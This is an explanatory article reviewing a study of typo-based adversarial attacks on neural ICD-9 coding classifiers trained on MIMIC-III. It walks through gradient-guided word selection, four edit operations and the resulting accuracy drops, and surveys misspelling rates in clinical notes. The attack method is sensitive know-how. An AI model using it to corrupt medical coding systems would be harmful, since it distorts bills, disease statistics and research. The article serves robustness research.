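# Character-level attacks on clinical text classifiers, and whether clinical notes are more exposed than standard English

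## Automatic medical coding and character-level attacks

Automatic medical coding software turns the written record of a hospital stay into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. Most of this software consists of text classifiers, programs that learn from past examples how to label texts. A character-level attack changes a few letters in a text so that the classifier makes mistakes but a human reader can still understand the text. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) built such an attack against a coding model and argued that clinical text leaves models more open to attack than standard English does. Their experiment covered only hospital documents, so support for the comparison has to come from elsewhere.

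### From hospital stay to bill

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, describe how US hospitals usually assign them. During the stay, staff enter test reports and notes into the patient's electronic record. At the end, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary of the diagnosis and treatment. Clinical coders then review the record and assign ICD codes, usually with some help from software. These codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of cases with its own payment rate.

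The codes draw fine distinctions. In ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, I50.21 stands for acute systolic heart failure and I50.31 for acute diastolic heart failure (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond ICD Codes*, 2026). Some distinctions affect payment. Insurers explain in Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that secondary diagnoses can move an admission into a higher-severity group, which pays the hospital more. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists uses in statistics on death and illness, epidemiology, clinical research and health financing. A wrong code can therefore distort a disease count or a research sample as well as a bill.

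Manual coding is slow and error-prone. Raja and Tuwani cite a figure of 25 to 43 minutes per patient, depending on the ICD version, and Gan and colleagues cite an estimate of $25 billion a year for coding errors and quality work in the United States. Hospitals have turned to software. Automated coding tools and AI scribes (programs that draft the visit note) are now standard across US health systems, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). Insurers blame these tools for higher bills. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's estimate of about $942 million over two years. The American Hospital Association had already rejected such accusations as unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

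The codes a program must predict depend on the country and the year. ICD-11 came into effect on January 1, 2022, and WHO counts 132 countries at various stages of implementing it. The United States still uses ICD-10. Its diagnosis list has more than 70,000 entries, and the update that took effect on October 1, 2026 added 190 codes and deleted 30, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026). Procedures have a separate list, ICD-10-PCS, which now holds 79,258 codes, according to *ERRATA*, a notice from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). NCVHS (2024), the committee that advises the US health department on data standards, recommended that the department put one office in charge of coordinating the use of ICD-11 for coding illness.

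Much of the research uses the ninth revision because of the data, though Liu and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Bridging the Version Gap* that this revision is no longer in active use.

### MIMIC-III and the prediction task

MIMIC-III is a public, de-identified database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 2001 to 2012, when American hospitals coded in ICD-9. Cheng and colleagues use a set of 52,723 documents from 41,126 patients, with 8,929 different codes. MIMIC-III is a default choice for coding research because it is large and public, although intensive-care patients are sicker than most and their records are harder to code.

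Researchers usually treat coding as multi-label classification, in which one document can have many correct labels. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the task as a function that takes a note x and returns a set of codes Ŷ from the full list C. A conventional classifier scores every code in C and assigns those whose score passes a threshold. A large language model can instead generate the codes as text, one unit at a time, and a small program then extracts the valid ones.

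Most codes are rare, and many studies keep only the 50 most frequent, which makes the task far easier and less like a coder's job. Gan and colleagues calculate that these 50 account for 33.92 percent of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no hospital stay has all its codes among them. Using only the top 50 can also reverse the ranking of models, as in a 2018 comparison that Gan and colleagues discuss, where a plain convolutional network beat the more elaborate CAML on the top 50 codes but lost to it on the full set. Raja and Tuwani attacked a top-50 model, so their results may not carry over to the full set.

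### How researchers score a coding model

Top-5 precision and the F1 score recur in this literature. Top-5 precision is the share of a model's five highest-ranked codes that are correct. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of assigned codes that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct codes that the model assigned, by the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table illustrates the difference with an invented hospital stay that has five correct codes. It gives the model's scores, which are compared with a threshold of 0.5, for the clean summary, the summary with "fibrillation" misspelled, and the summary with both "fibrillation" and "pneumonia" misspelled.

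| Code | Correct? | Clean | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | yes | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hypertension | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Atrial fibrillation | yes | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Diabetes | no | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pneumonia | yes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Acute kidney failure | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anemia | no | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Top-5 precision** | | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.60** |
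| **F1** | | **0.67** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

On the clean text, four of the five highest-ranked codes are correct, so top-5 precision is 4/5. Four codes pass the threshold and three of those are correct, which gives P = 3/4, R = 3/5 and F1 = 0.67. The first typo pushes atrial fibrillation below the threshold, and F1 drops to 0.50. Top-5 precision stays at 4/5 because kidney failure, another correct code, replaces it in the top five. The second typo affects pneumonia, which was already below the threshold, so F1 does not change. But anemia, an incorrect code, enters the top five, and top-5 precision falls to 3/5. An attack can therefore look mild on one measure and serious on the other. Top-5 precision is also limited by the number of correct codes for a stay, so a stay with only three can never score above 0.6.

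Micro-F1 pools the right and wrong assignments for all codes across the test set before calculating F1, so it mostly reflects common codes. Macro-F1 averages the separate F1 scores for each code, which gives a rare disease the same weight as hypertension.

On the top 50 codes of MIMIC-III, Wang and colleagues obtained a micro-F1 of 62.5 (out of 100) with a plain convolutional network and 68.1 with PLM-ICD, a classifier that adapts a pretrained language model. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, reached 73.6 when they trained it on the task, but at most 18.2 when they only prompted it. On their full code set, PLM-ICD scored higher than the best of the trained language models, 59.7 against 56.6. Liu and Nguyen report 61.8 on a similar set for a model trained on ICD-9 and ICD-10 records together.

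Automatic coding models are not close to the accuracy of a good human coder. Gan and colleagues measured PLM-ICD's code accuracy on MIMIC-III at 44 percent, where accuracy is the overlap between predicted and correct codes divided by their union. The median for human coders across 32 British studies was 83.2 percent, though those studies defined accuracy inconsistently. A coding model therefore makes many errors even before it is attacked.

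### What a model does with the letters

A neural network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into units called tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. How a typo changes the network's input depends on the units chosen.

Word tokenization uses a fixed vocabulary built from the training documents, usually leaving out words that occur only once or twice. Every word outside the vocabulary becomes the same placeholder, the unknown token. If "pnuemonia" is not in the vocabulary, the model receives the same input as it would for a rare surname. But a misspelling that occurs often enough in the training notes has its own entry and vector.

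Word-piece tokenization and the similar byte-pair encoding keep a vocabulary of frequent words and fragments, and build unfamiliar words from the fragments. Such a tokenizer might keep "pneumonia" whole but split "pnuemonia" into "pn", "ue", "mon" and "ia". This preserves every letter, but the model has rarely seen those fragments in that order. Raja and Tuwani expected typos to break these vocabularies too, though they did not test any. Character tokenization makes each letter its own token, so "pneumonia" and "pnuemonia" are both nine tokens long and differ in two positions, but the model has to process a much longer sequence.

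These studies mostly use two types of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text. Each filter covers a few neighboring tokens at a time and responds strongly to particular patterns. In the simplest version, which Raja and Tuwani attacked, max pooling then keeps only each filter's highest response in the document, and a final layer turns those values into a score for every code. CAML replaces max pooling with attention, a weighted average over positions in the text, with separate weights for each code.

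A transformer uses attention in every layer to update each token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors, so the words around a misspelled term can contribute to how the network represents it. PLM-ICD is built on a transformer that was pretrained on medical text and then adapted to coding, and it processes long discharge summaries in segments. Large language models such as Qwen3 are also transformers.

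### Typos as attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model errs but a human reader still understands it. Changing "ileum", part of the gut, to "ilium", part of the hip bone, takes only one letter, but it may mislead the reader as well as the model. If it does, the change has made the note false and doesn't meet this definition.

Raja and Tuwani used four operations, each meant to resemble an ordinary slip at the keyboard:

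| Operation | What changes | "pneumonia" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | an extra letter goes in | pneumlonia |
| Delete | a letter drops out | pnemonia |
| Swap | two letters trade places | pnuemonia |
| Replace | a neighboring key takes a letter's place | pneumpnia |

The attacker's budget, K, is the maximum number of edits allowed in one document. The attacker looks for a version within K edits of the original that lowers the model's score. The same budget can change a larger share of a shorter text. For example, 14 edited words are 1 percent of a 1,400-word discharge summary but 70 percent of a 20-word product review.

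How well the attacker can use the edit budget depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which estimate how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in each word's vector. The words with the largest gradients are the most promising targets. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit altered documents and see the output, which may be a score for every code or only the final list of codes. Finding good edits then takes many trials, or a substitute model on which the attacker can practice.

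Researchers imitate natural typos with random noise, which places errors without regard to their effect on the model. Most random edits in a long summary fall on words that hardly affect any code, whereas an attacker targets words that do, such as "tracheostomy". A model can therefore perform well under random noise but poorly under chosen edits, so a result for one kind of error is weak evidence about the other.

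### Three meanings of "more exposed"

Raja and Tuwani reason that clinicians write in a hurry and so produce more typos and non-standard acronyms than other writers. They conclude that this makes clinical natural language processing models "more susceptible to adversarial samples" than a model trained on a standard English dataset. The inference from noisy text to vulnerable models is open to doubt. Noisy training notes might make a model fragile, but they might also make it more robust, since a model trained often enough on "pnuemonia" has learned something about that spelling.

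The conclusion that clinical notes are more exposed could also mean that classifiers are less accurate on unedited notes, even without an attacker. Researchers can test this by scoring a model on a set of notes, then correcting the spelling, writing out the abbreviations and scoring it again. How often errors occur in real notes matters here, but a count of typos doesn't measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

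The claim might also be that each malicious edit does more damage in clinical text, so that when the same type of model is attacked with the same edit budget, its score falls further on clinical text than on standard English. This is the most natural reading of "susceptible to adversarial samples", but it is hard to test fairly because datasets differ in document length, number of labels and how well models score before any attack. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, is a drop of 15 points, or a quarter of the starting score. Which of two datasets appears more vulnerable can depend on whether a researcher compares absolute or relative drops.

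Malicious edits might be harder to notice in clinical notes. Ten planted typos would stand out in a newspaper article but might go unnoticed in a note that already contained twenty. If so, a high rate of natural typos would help the attacker even if the classifier handled misspellings as well as any model trained on standard English. Testing this requires planting errors among the natural ones and checking whether readers, or a program that detects suspicious spellings, can tell them apart.

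## The typo attack on a diagnosis-code classifier

In September 2020 Raja and Tuwani measured how far a diagnosis-code classifier's accuracy falls when an attacker adds a few misspellings that look like ordinary typing mistakes. They took the classifier from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* by Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), and the typos and the method of choosing which words to misspell from *Adv-BERT* by Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020). Raja and Tuwani believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in clinical text, although *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* by Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) had tested typo attacks on medical text that April.

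### The data

The experiment used MIMIC-III discharge summaries and only the 50 most frequent of the 8,921 ICD-9 codes that occur in them. Raja and Tuwani dropped the rest because hospital coders had missed some codes and confused others, which makes the full set noisy, and because an attack on rare codes seemed too easy. A model may recognize a rare disease by a keyword or two, and an attacker only has to add or remove those words. Raja and Tuwani expected a model to have learned more than a few keywords for a frequent code.

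They kept summaries with at least one of the 50 codes and used 8,067 for training, 1,574 for validation (checking the model during development) and 1,730 for testing. Mullenbach and colleagues had used a split of the same sizes, after cutting the training set to match an earlier study. Their training set for the full code list was about six times as large, with 47,724 summaries. The 8,067 training summaries have an average of 5.7 of the 50 codes each.

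Raja and Tuwani write that they merged all of each patient's discharge summaries and had 47,427 documents left, but this cannot be right, because only about 41,000 patients in MIMIC-III have discharge summaries. Mullenbach and colleagues only merged addenda into the summary of the same stay, and kept all of a patient's stays on one side of the split. Raja and Tuwani probably did the same, since the sizes of the two datasets match.

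Mullenbach and colleagues removed every token without a letter in it, so "500" disappeared but "250mg" stayed, and put the remaining text in lower case. They then replaced each word that appeared fewer than three times in the training documents with the unknown token. Most planted typos also become this token. The resulting vocabulary had 51,917 words. They cut off any document after 2,500 tokens.

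### Two networks and one target

Raja and Tuwani rebuilt two convolutional networks from the 2018 paper. In the original max-pooling network, each word's vector has 100 numbers, and there are 500 filters that each cover four words at a time. Call the response of filter j at position n in the document hₙⱼ. Max pooling produces a list v, which the output layer turns into a probability ŷₗ for every code l:

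vⱼ = maxₙ hₙⱼ

ŷₗ = σ(βₗ · v + bₗ)

Here βₗ is a list of weights the network learned for code l, bₗ is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All 50 codes share the same v. The attention network, CAML, instead computes a separate list for each code, vₗ = Σₙ αₗₙ hₙ, where the weights αₗₙ add up to 1.

The rebuilt max-pooling network matched the original closely, but the rebuilt attention network did not:

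| | Max pooling, 2018 | Max pooling, 2020 | Attention, 2018 | Attention, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 precision | 0.620 | 0.62 | 0.609 | 0.54 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.614 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.576 | 0.55 | 0.532 | 0.49 |

Raja and Tuwani attacked only the max-pooling network because it did better than CAML on every measure and was much faster to train and run. Speed mattered because the attack runs the classifier on a new copy of the document for each typo it tries. Accuracy was a weaker reason, since most of the gap in 2020 came from the rebuilt copy of CAML. In 2018 the two networks were only 0.011 apart on top-5 precision, and Mullenbach and colleagues suspected that CAML's ten-word filters made it too large for the small training set. Such problems with rebuilt models are common in this field. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), a replication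 study, found that several published coding models performed poorly because of weak configurations.

The max-pooling network was still a sensible target. *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment*, a comparison of coding models, also found that a carefully trained plain CNN beats attention-based models on frequent MIMIC-III codes. But the typo experiment does not show whether attention would have made the typos less harmful. The target was also not the best model of its day, although Raja and Tuwani thought it was. *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) lists HyperCore, a 2020 network, with a top-5 precision of 0.632 on the same task. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) has since outperformed earlier models on ICD-9 and ICD-10 benchmarks by combining a pretrained language model with extra medical terms for each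 code.

### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a document X and its correct codes, and looks for a misspelled version X + δ such that

q(X + δ) ≤ q(X), with ‖δ‖ ≤ K.

Here q is top-5 precision, δ stands for the misspellings and K is the budget. The search goes through the same five steps for every edit:

1. Split the current version of the document into words and compute a gradient for each word.
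2. Choose one word that has not yet been misspelled. The "maximum gradient" strategy takes the word with the largest gradient, and the "random" strategy takes any word.
3. Write out every possible typo of that word, using the four operations: insert, delete, swap and replace.
4. Make one copy of the document for each typo, run the classifier on all the copies and compute their top-5 precision.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest top-5 precision and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

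The gradient of word wᵢ is

G(wᵢ) = ∇L(wᵢ, y),

where y stands for the correct codes and the derivative is with respect to the word's vector. L is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Mullenbach and colleagues used binary cross-entropy,

L = −Σₗ [yₗ log ŷₗ + (1 − yₗ) log(1 − ŷₗ)],

with yₗ equal to 1 if code l is correct and 0 if it is not. The loss grows when the network gives a correct code a low probability or a wrong code a high one. Since a word's vector has many numbers, so does its gradient, and the attacker needs a single figure to rank words by. Sun and colleagues use the length of the gradient vector. Raja and Tuwani don't specify their figure but presumably did the same.

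In a max-pooling network, a word affects the output only if it helped produce the highest response of at least one filter. All other words, which make up much of a long document, have a gradient of exactly zero, so the maximum gradient strategy skips them.

The length of a gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to a word, but the attacker also needs to know whether a typo will raise or lower the loss. If a typo changes the word's vector from w to u, the loss changes by approximately (u − w) · G(w). This product can be negative even when G(w) is long, in which case the typo helps the network. A word that misled the classifier into a wrong code can therefore rank as high as one that supported a correct code. Step 4 is supposed to separate the two by checking each typo's actual effect.

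Step 4 also takes most of the computing time. The word "tracheostomy" alone has 12 possible deletions, 11 swaps of neighboring letters and, if any letter can go anywhere, more than 300 insertions. One run over the test documents took 8 to 16 hours on a Tesla K80 graphics processor, so Raja and Tuwani stopped at a budget of 30.

### Results

They ran the attack on 1,725 summaries, five fewer than are in the test set, and did not explain the difference. The table shows top-5 precision at each budget. The shares are based on an assumed average length of 1,400 words, and the losses are relative to the starting score of 0.62.

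| Edits | Share of words | Chosen by gradient | Loss | Chosen at random | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | | 0.62 | |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.549 | 11% | 0.592 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.462 | 25% | 0.574 | 7% |
| 30 | 2.1% | 0.377 | 39% | 0.567 | 9% |

Before the attack, an average of 3.1 of the network's five highest-ranked codes were correct. That average fell to 1.9 after 30 edits to words with large gradients and to 2.8 after 30 edits to random words. Ten edits to words with large gradients lowered it more than 30 random edits did.

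As the budget grew, each additional ten edits chosen by gradient lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.09. This effect showed no sign of leveling off at 30 edits, so a larger budget would probably have lowered the score further. Successive sets of ten random edits lowered it by 0.028, 0.018 and 0.007. Raja and Tuwani warned that random typos might do more harm at higher budgets, but in their results each additional ten lowered the score by less than the ten before. They report one number per setting and no repeat runs, so the 0.007 drop could be chance.

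Changing "less than 3%" of the words, the figure in the paper's abstract, is a larger change for this task than it sounds. In *CoLa-ICD*, Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman point out that a code often rests on only a few short cues in a long note, such as the name of a diagnosis, a procedure or a drug. With 5.7 codes per summary, 30 edits come to about five for every correct code, which may be enough to misspell much of the evidence for each one.

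The gap between chosen and random edits is also large outside clinical text. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), which is in Raja and Tuwani's reference list, attacked a CNN of the same basic design that classified English film reviews as positive or negative. Chosen edits to an average of 4.2 percent of the words reversed the verdict on 90.5 percent of reviews, compared with only 1.3 percent when 10 percent of the words were changed at random. These percentages can't be compared directly with a fall in top-5 precision, because reversing one yes-or-no verdict is a different task from pushing several codes down a ranking, and because *TextBugger* also replaced some words with similar ones.

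### From misspelled words to changed codes

Raja and Tuwani print extracts from the summaries that changed most. In one of them, ten edits lowered top-5 precision from 0.8 to 0.2. The original mentions "a tracheostomy tube and right subclavian line" and later a collapsed lung during the tracheostomy. The published extract shows four of the edits:

| Original | After the attack | Operation |
|---|---|---|
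| tracheostomy (first mention) | tacheostomy | delete |
| tube | ttube | insert |
| tracheostomy (second mention) | tacheostomy | delete |
| pneumothorax | pneumothroax | swap |

The network's five highest-ranked codes changed as follows:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Insertion of Sengstaken tube | Pneumonia |
| Pneumonia | Unspecified pleural effusion |
| Respiratory ventilation | Insertion of Sengstaken tube |
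| Venous catheterization | Anemia |
| Arterial catheterization | Acute post-hemorrhagic anemia |

The two scores are enough to work out which of the changed codes were correct. Pneumonia and the Sengstaken tube (a balloon tube that stops bleeding in the gullet) appear in both lists. The first list has only one error, so at least one of these two codes is correct. The second list has only one correct code, so the other must be wrong, which makes it the first list's one error. The attack therefore removed three correct codes, ventilation and both catheterizations, and replaced them with three wrong ones, the fluid around the lung and the two anemias.

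The loss of the ventilation code makes medical sense. A tracheostomy is an opening in the windpipe, and intensive-care patients who have one are often on a ventilator, so the network could well have relied on the word to predict ventilation. The loss of the venous catheter code is harder to explain, because a subclavian line is a venous catheter and the phrase "right subclavian line" is still intact in the attacked extract. One of the six edits outside the extract may have caused it.

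In another summary, 20 edits cut top-5 precision from 1.0 to 0.2. The patient had undergone heart bypass surgery, and the attack misspelled words including "cabg" (coronary artery bypass graft), "grafting", "bypass", "hypertension" and "hyperlipidemia". The network's top five no longer included the codes for the bypass and for coronary artery disease, but it still included the one for the heart-lung machine, which is used in open-heart surgery. A human coder would probably question that code appearing without any heart operation.

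Both examples cast doubt on the idea that a model learns more than keywords for frequent codes. The codes were among the 50 most common in the database, yet the network stopped predicting them after a few misspellings of the words that name them.

Some of the printed edits also fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely, because they turn one medical abbreviation into another. "Cabg" became "cbg", which clinicians use for capillary blood glucose. In a third summary, "tfs", for tube feeds, became "tfts", the usual abbreviation for thyroid function tests. A doctor would probably work out the intended meaning from the context, but Raja and Tuwani did not test this on readers.

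### Limits of the experiment

Raja and Tuwani used the random strategy to simulate natural typos, and concluded from its small effect that the model is "some what robust" to them. The strategy picks a word at random but then tries every typo of that word and keeps the most harmful one, which makes it harsher than natural error. However, it is also as likely to misspell "the" as "cholecystectomy", which makes it milder, since a hurried writer has many more chances to mistype a long medical term.

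The choice of the worst typo may matter less than it appears to. Almost every misspelling of "tracheostomy" is outside the vocabulary, so almost every candidate in step 4 gives the network the same input. The choice matters mainly when a typo is itself a known word, as when "feeds" became "fees". A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022) altered the names of certain cancers in documents that a CNN sorted by cancer type. They swapped letters, deleted one, shuffled all of them or shuffled only the middle ones. Micro-F1 fell from 0.9623 to 0.9230 in all four cases.

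The summaries are real hospital documents, and they also contained natural errors before the attack began. One of the printed originals has "occured", for example. The 0.62 baseline therefore already includes any harm from such errors, and the random arm measures only the effect of adding more.

Top-5 precision is too coarse to guide the attack well, because for a single document it can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A typo that halves the probability of a correct code doesn't lower the score as long as the code stays in the top five, so in many rounds every candidate typo must have the same score. Raja and Tuwani don't explain how their program chose among ties. Ranking the candidates by their effect on the loss would have let the attacker do damage gradually, and might well have produced a stronger attack.

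Some attacks improved the model's answers. In the summary with the tube feeds, ten edits raised top-5 precision from 0.2 to 0.8. By the same arithmetic as before, the original top five wrongly included tube feeding, a urinary infection and a pneumonia caused by inhaled food or vomit. The attack misspelled "tube", "feeds" and "nutrition", the tube-feeding code dropped out, and correct codes moved up. These words had large gradients because the network relied on them, in this case for a wrong answer. Another summary went from 0.4 to 1.0 after 20 edits. Both results violate the formal condition that the score must not rise. They were possible because the search misspells a word in every round, even if no typo of that word does any harm. Raja and Tuwani lacked the time to correct this and note that a correction would make the average drop larger. The figure of 0.377 therefore understates what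 an attacker with 30 edits could achieve against this network.

The codes used as correct answers are imperfect. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that hospital coders had left out up to 35 percent of the most frequently assigned codes in MIMIC-III, and the typo experiment used only frequent codes. Some of the "wrong" codes that entered the top five, such as anemia in an intensive-care patient, may have been correct but missing from the record. Missing codes affect the scores both before and after the attack, so they make the absolute scores more doubtful than the size of the drop.

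A low top-5 precision also isn't enough to determine what a hospital would have billed. Raja and Tuwani report F1 scores for the clean text but not for the attacked text, so it is unclear how many codes crossed the threshold for assignment in either direction. Their attack pushes the model toward any error, whereas someone who wanted a higher payment would need a particular code to appear. It is also a white-box attack, so the attacker must know the network's internals, as well as the correct codes, which are used to compute both the loss and the score.

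### The sentence about standard English

Raja and Tuwani compare clinical text with standard English in two sentences of the discussion, but not in the abstract. They say that clinical documents contain "higher than average typos and non-standard acronyms" and that clinical models are therefore "more susceptible to adversarial samples compared to a regular NLP [natural language processing] model". They cite no source for either claim.

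The wording presents a conjecture as a finding. Raja and Tuwani did not train a model on standard English, attack one or compare their results with published figures for one. The 39 percent loss shows that this network is vulnerable, but not that it is more vulnerable than another. They also did not test the proposed cause. The attack misspelled both acronyms, such as "cabg" and "ercp" (a procedure on the bile ducts), and full words, such as "tracheostomy", and they did not measure the harm from each separately. Their one result on untargeted typos suggests that the network handled them fairly well, which doesn't support the idea that noisy writing had left it fragile.

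A proper control would have been to train the same network on ordinary English documents of about 1,400 words, each with about six correct labels out of 50, and attack it with the same budgets. This would test whether clinical notes are more vulnerable than ordinary English, but not whether hurried writing is the reason, because clinical text also differs in its vocabulary and in how it repeats information. To test that, a researcher could correct the typos and write out the acronyms in the clinical notes, then retrain the network and repeat the attack. If the attack reduced performance by as much as before, typos and acronyms would not be the cause.

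As a rougher check, Raja and Tuwani could have sorted the 1,725 summaries they already had by the share of unknown tokens in the original text, then compared how far the scores fell in the cleanest and noisiest groups. The result would have been only suggestive, because rare names and drugs also become unknown tokens, but it would have provided a measurement to test a claim that they supported by reasoning alone.

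## How many errors and abbreviations clinical notes contain

Raja and Tuwani argue from the premise that clinical documents contain more typos and non-standard acronyms than ordinary writing. Counts of abbreviations mostly support the claim about acronyms, but the evidence on typos is much weaker. Published misspelling rates for clinical notes run from 0.1 to 10 percent of words, and the lowest fall within the range for newspapers.

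### Where the misspelling rates come from

*Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Free-Text* (Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans, 2017) lists spelling error rates of 0.1, 0.4, 4, 7 and 10 percent from earlier studies. Much of this spread comes from how researchers counted errors and cited one another.

*A UMLS-based spell checker for natural language processing in vaccine safety* (Tolentino, Matters and colleagues, 2007) quoted the 4 and 7 percent figures from other sources. The 4 percent was an estimate for a veterans' hospital in Connecticut, and the 7 percent came from *Assessing the Feasibility of Large-Scale Natural Language Processing* (Hersh, Campbell and Malveau, 1997). Tolentino and colleagues themselves checked 8,131 words of Canadian reports on vaccine side effects and found 43 misspellings, or 0.5 percent.

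Hersh and colleagues studied 238,898 dictated reports from an Oregon hospital's 1995 records. Counting each distinct word once, however often it appeared, they estimated that 6,171 of 124,993 words were misspellings, or 4.9 percent. The 7 percent may be a slip, because a neighboring row of their table gives 7.3 percent for words that were probably correct.

A share of distinct words is a poor guide to how often errors occur in running text, because each misspelling is rare. The average word in the Oregon reports appeared 613.9 times, but the average misspelling appeared only 2.4 times. The rate per running word is therefore

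(6,171 × 2.4) / (124,993 × 613.9) ≈ 0.0002,

or 0.02 percent. This leaves out about 1,200 distinct misspellings with a doubled letter, such as "reccomended", which Hersh and colleagues had already matched to known words by rule. If those were as frequent as the other words matched by rule, the rate rises to about 0.05 percent. Later researchers have overlooked the difference between distinct and running words. Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, cite the Oregon study for the statement that misspellings sometimes make up "5% of all content".

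The 10 percent figure is also uncertain. *Characteristics of Patient Records and Clinical Corpora* (Dalianis, 2018) attributes it to a 2003 study of French clinical text by Ruch and colleagues. But Tolentino and colleagues describe an earlier paper by the same group as finding a misspelling rate 10 percent higher than in newspapers. If that means a relative increase, the rate would be well under 1 percent of words.

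The French figure has still become standard for patient records. *Detection of Hospital Acquired Infections in sparse and noisy Swedish patient records* (Ehrentraut, Tanushi and colleagues, 2012) put it in a table beside rates of 0.05 to 0.44 percent for newspapers. *Detection of Spelling Errors in Swedish Clinical Text* (Uddin and Dalianis, 2014) reprinted the table, and Dalianis used it again in 2018. The table compares one French figure with English ones, though it appears to compare clinical writing in general with other writing.

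### Words missing from the dictionary

Many counts begin with a program that flags every word missing from its dictionaries, but in clinical text a large share of the flagged words are correct. About 23 percent of the distinct words in the Oregon reports matched none of the medical vocabularies, the common-word list, the patient names or the rules that Hersh and colleagues tried. They read a tenth of these words in context and judged that 77.9 percent of those they could classify were correct or probably correct. These included names of people and products, rare medical terms such as "nephroblastomatosis", and hospital coinages such as "dipsticked", for testing urine with a paper strip.

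Uddin and Dalianis had the same problem with 100 Swedish patient records. Their program flagged 12 percent of the words as errors. They lowered the rate to 7.6 percent after a native speaker read the 1,000 most frequent flagged words and found that many were correct. The correct words it had flagged included compounds such as "lungrtg", the Swedish shorthand for a lung X-ray. The lower figure is also doubtful, because they report 7,391 remaining errors in 151,924 words, which is 4.9 percent. Dalianis reports that another team found an error rate of only 1.1 percent in a smaller part of the same Swedish collection.

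Shorthand can far outnumber real errors in a count of misspellings. Before looking for misspellings, Tolentino and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules to expand abbreviations and contractions, such as "Dx" for "diagnosis". The rules changed 9 percent of the words in the test reports, about 18 times the number of misspellings that human readers found. Even after this step, only 32 of the 68 words the spell checker flagged were errors.

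Dictionaries also miss errors that form another word. Dalianis gives an example from a Swedish record in which the writer typed "inger förtroende" (gives confidence) instead of "inget förtroende" (no confidence). Kukich (1992), in the survey *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, reports that such errors made up 40 percent of the misspellings in a collection of high school essays. A dictionary-based count can therefore be too high, because it includes correct words that aren't in the dictionary, or too low, because it misses errors that form real words.

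### Which notes and words have the most errors

Workman and colleagues compared misspellings in 50,000 surgical pathology reports and 26,786 emergency department notes from the US Veterans Health Administration. A program searched each set for misspellings of its 1,000 most frequent words, and three of the researchers checked the results. They confirmed 48 misspelled forms in the pathology reports and 211 in the emergency notes.

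This is the basis for their claim that emergency staff made over four times as many errors. The comparison counts distinct misspelled forms of common words, and the paper doesn't give the length of the notes or how often each form appeared, so the true ratio of errors per word could be higher or lower. It is still plausible that emergency staff made more errors. Dalianis describes pathology reports as more carefully written than other records, and notes that daily notes may contain more errors than discharge letters, which have more readers.

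The two groups made similar kinds of errors:

| Error | Pathology reports | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted letter | 52.1% | 48.8% |
| Extra letter | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Swapped letters | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Wrong letter | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Several or mixed | 6.3% | 4.2% |

Raja and Tuwani's four operations cover about 95 percent of these misspellings, so their planted typos have a realistic form. Omissions make up a smaller share of errors in some other writing. Kukich reports that they accounted for 34 percent of the errors in a large collection of scientific text, where 94 percent of misspellings contained a single error. In the high school essays, 31 percent of misspellings contained more than one error.

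Some misspellings recur. Workman and colleagues considered only forms that appeared at least five times, and found eight versions of "presents" in the emergency notes alone. Misspellings this frequent would have had their own entries in the vocabulary of the network that Raja and Tuwani attacked. Others are too rare for that. Fivez and colleagues searched MIMIC-III for words that appeared five times or fewer and were missing from their dictionary. After setting aside abbreviations and shorthand, they had 873 examples of 357 different misspellings, including "phebilitis" for "phlebitis" and "sympots" for "symptoms".

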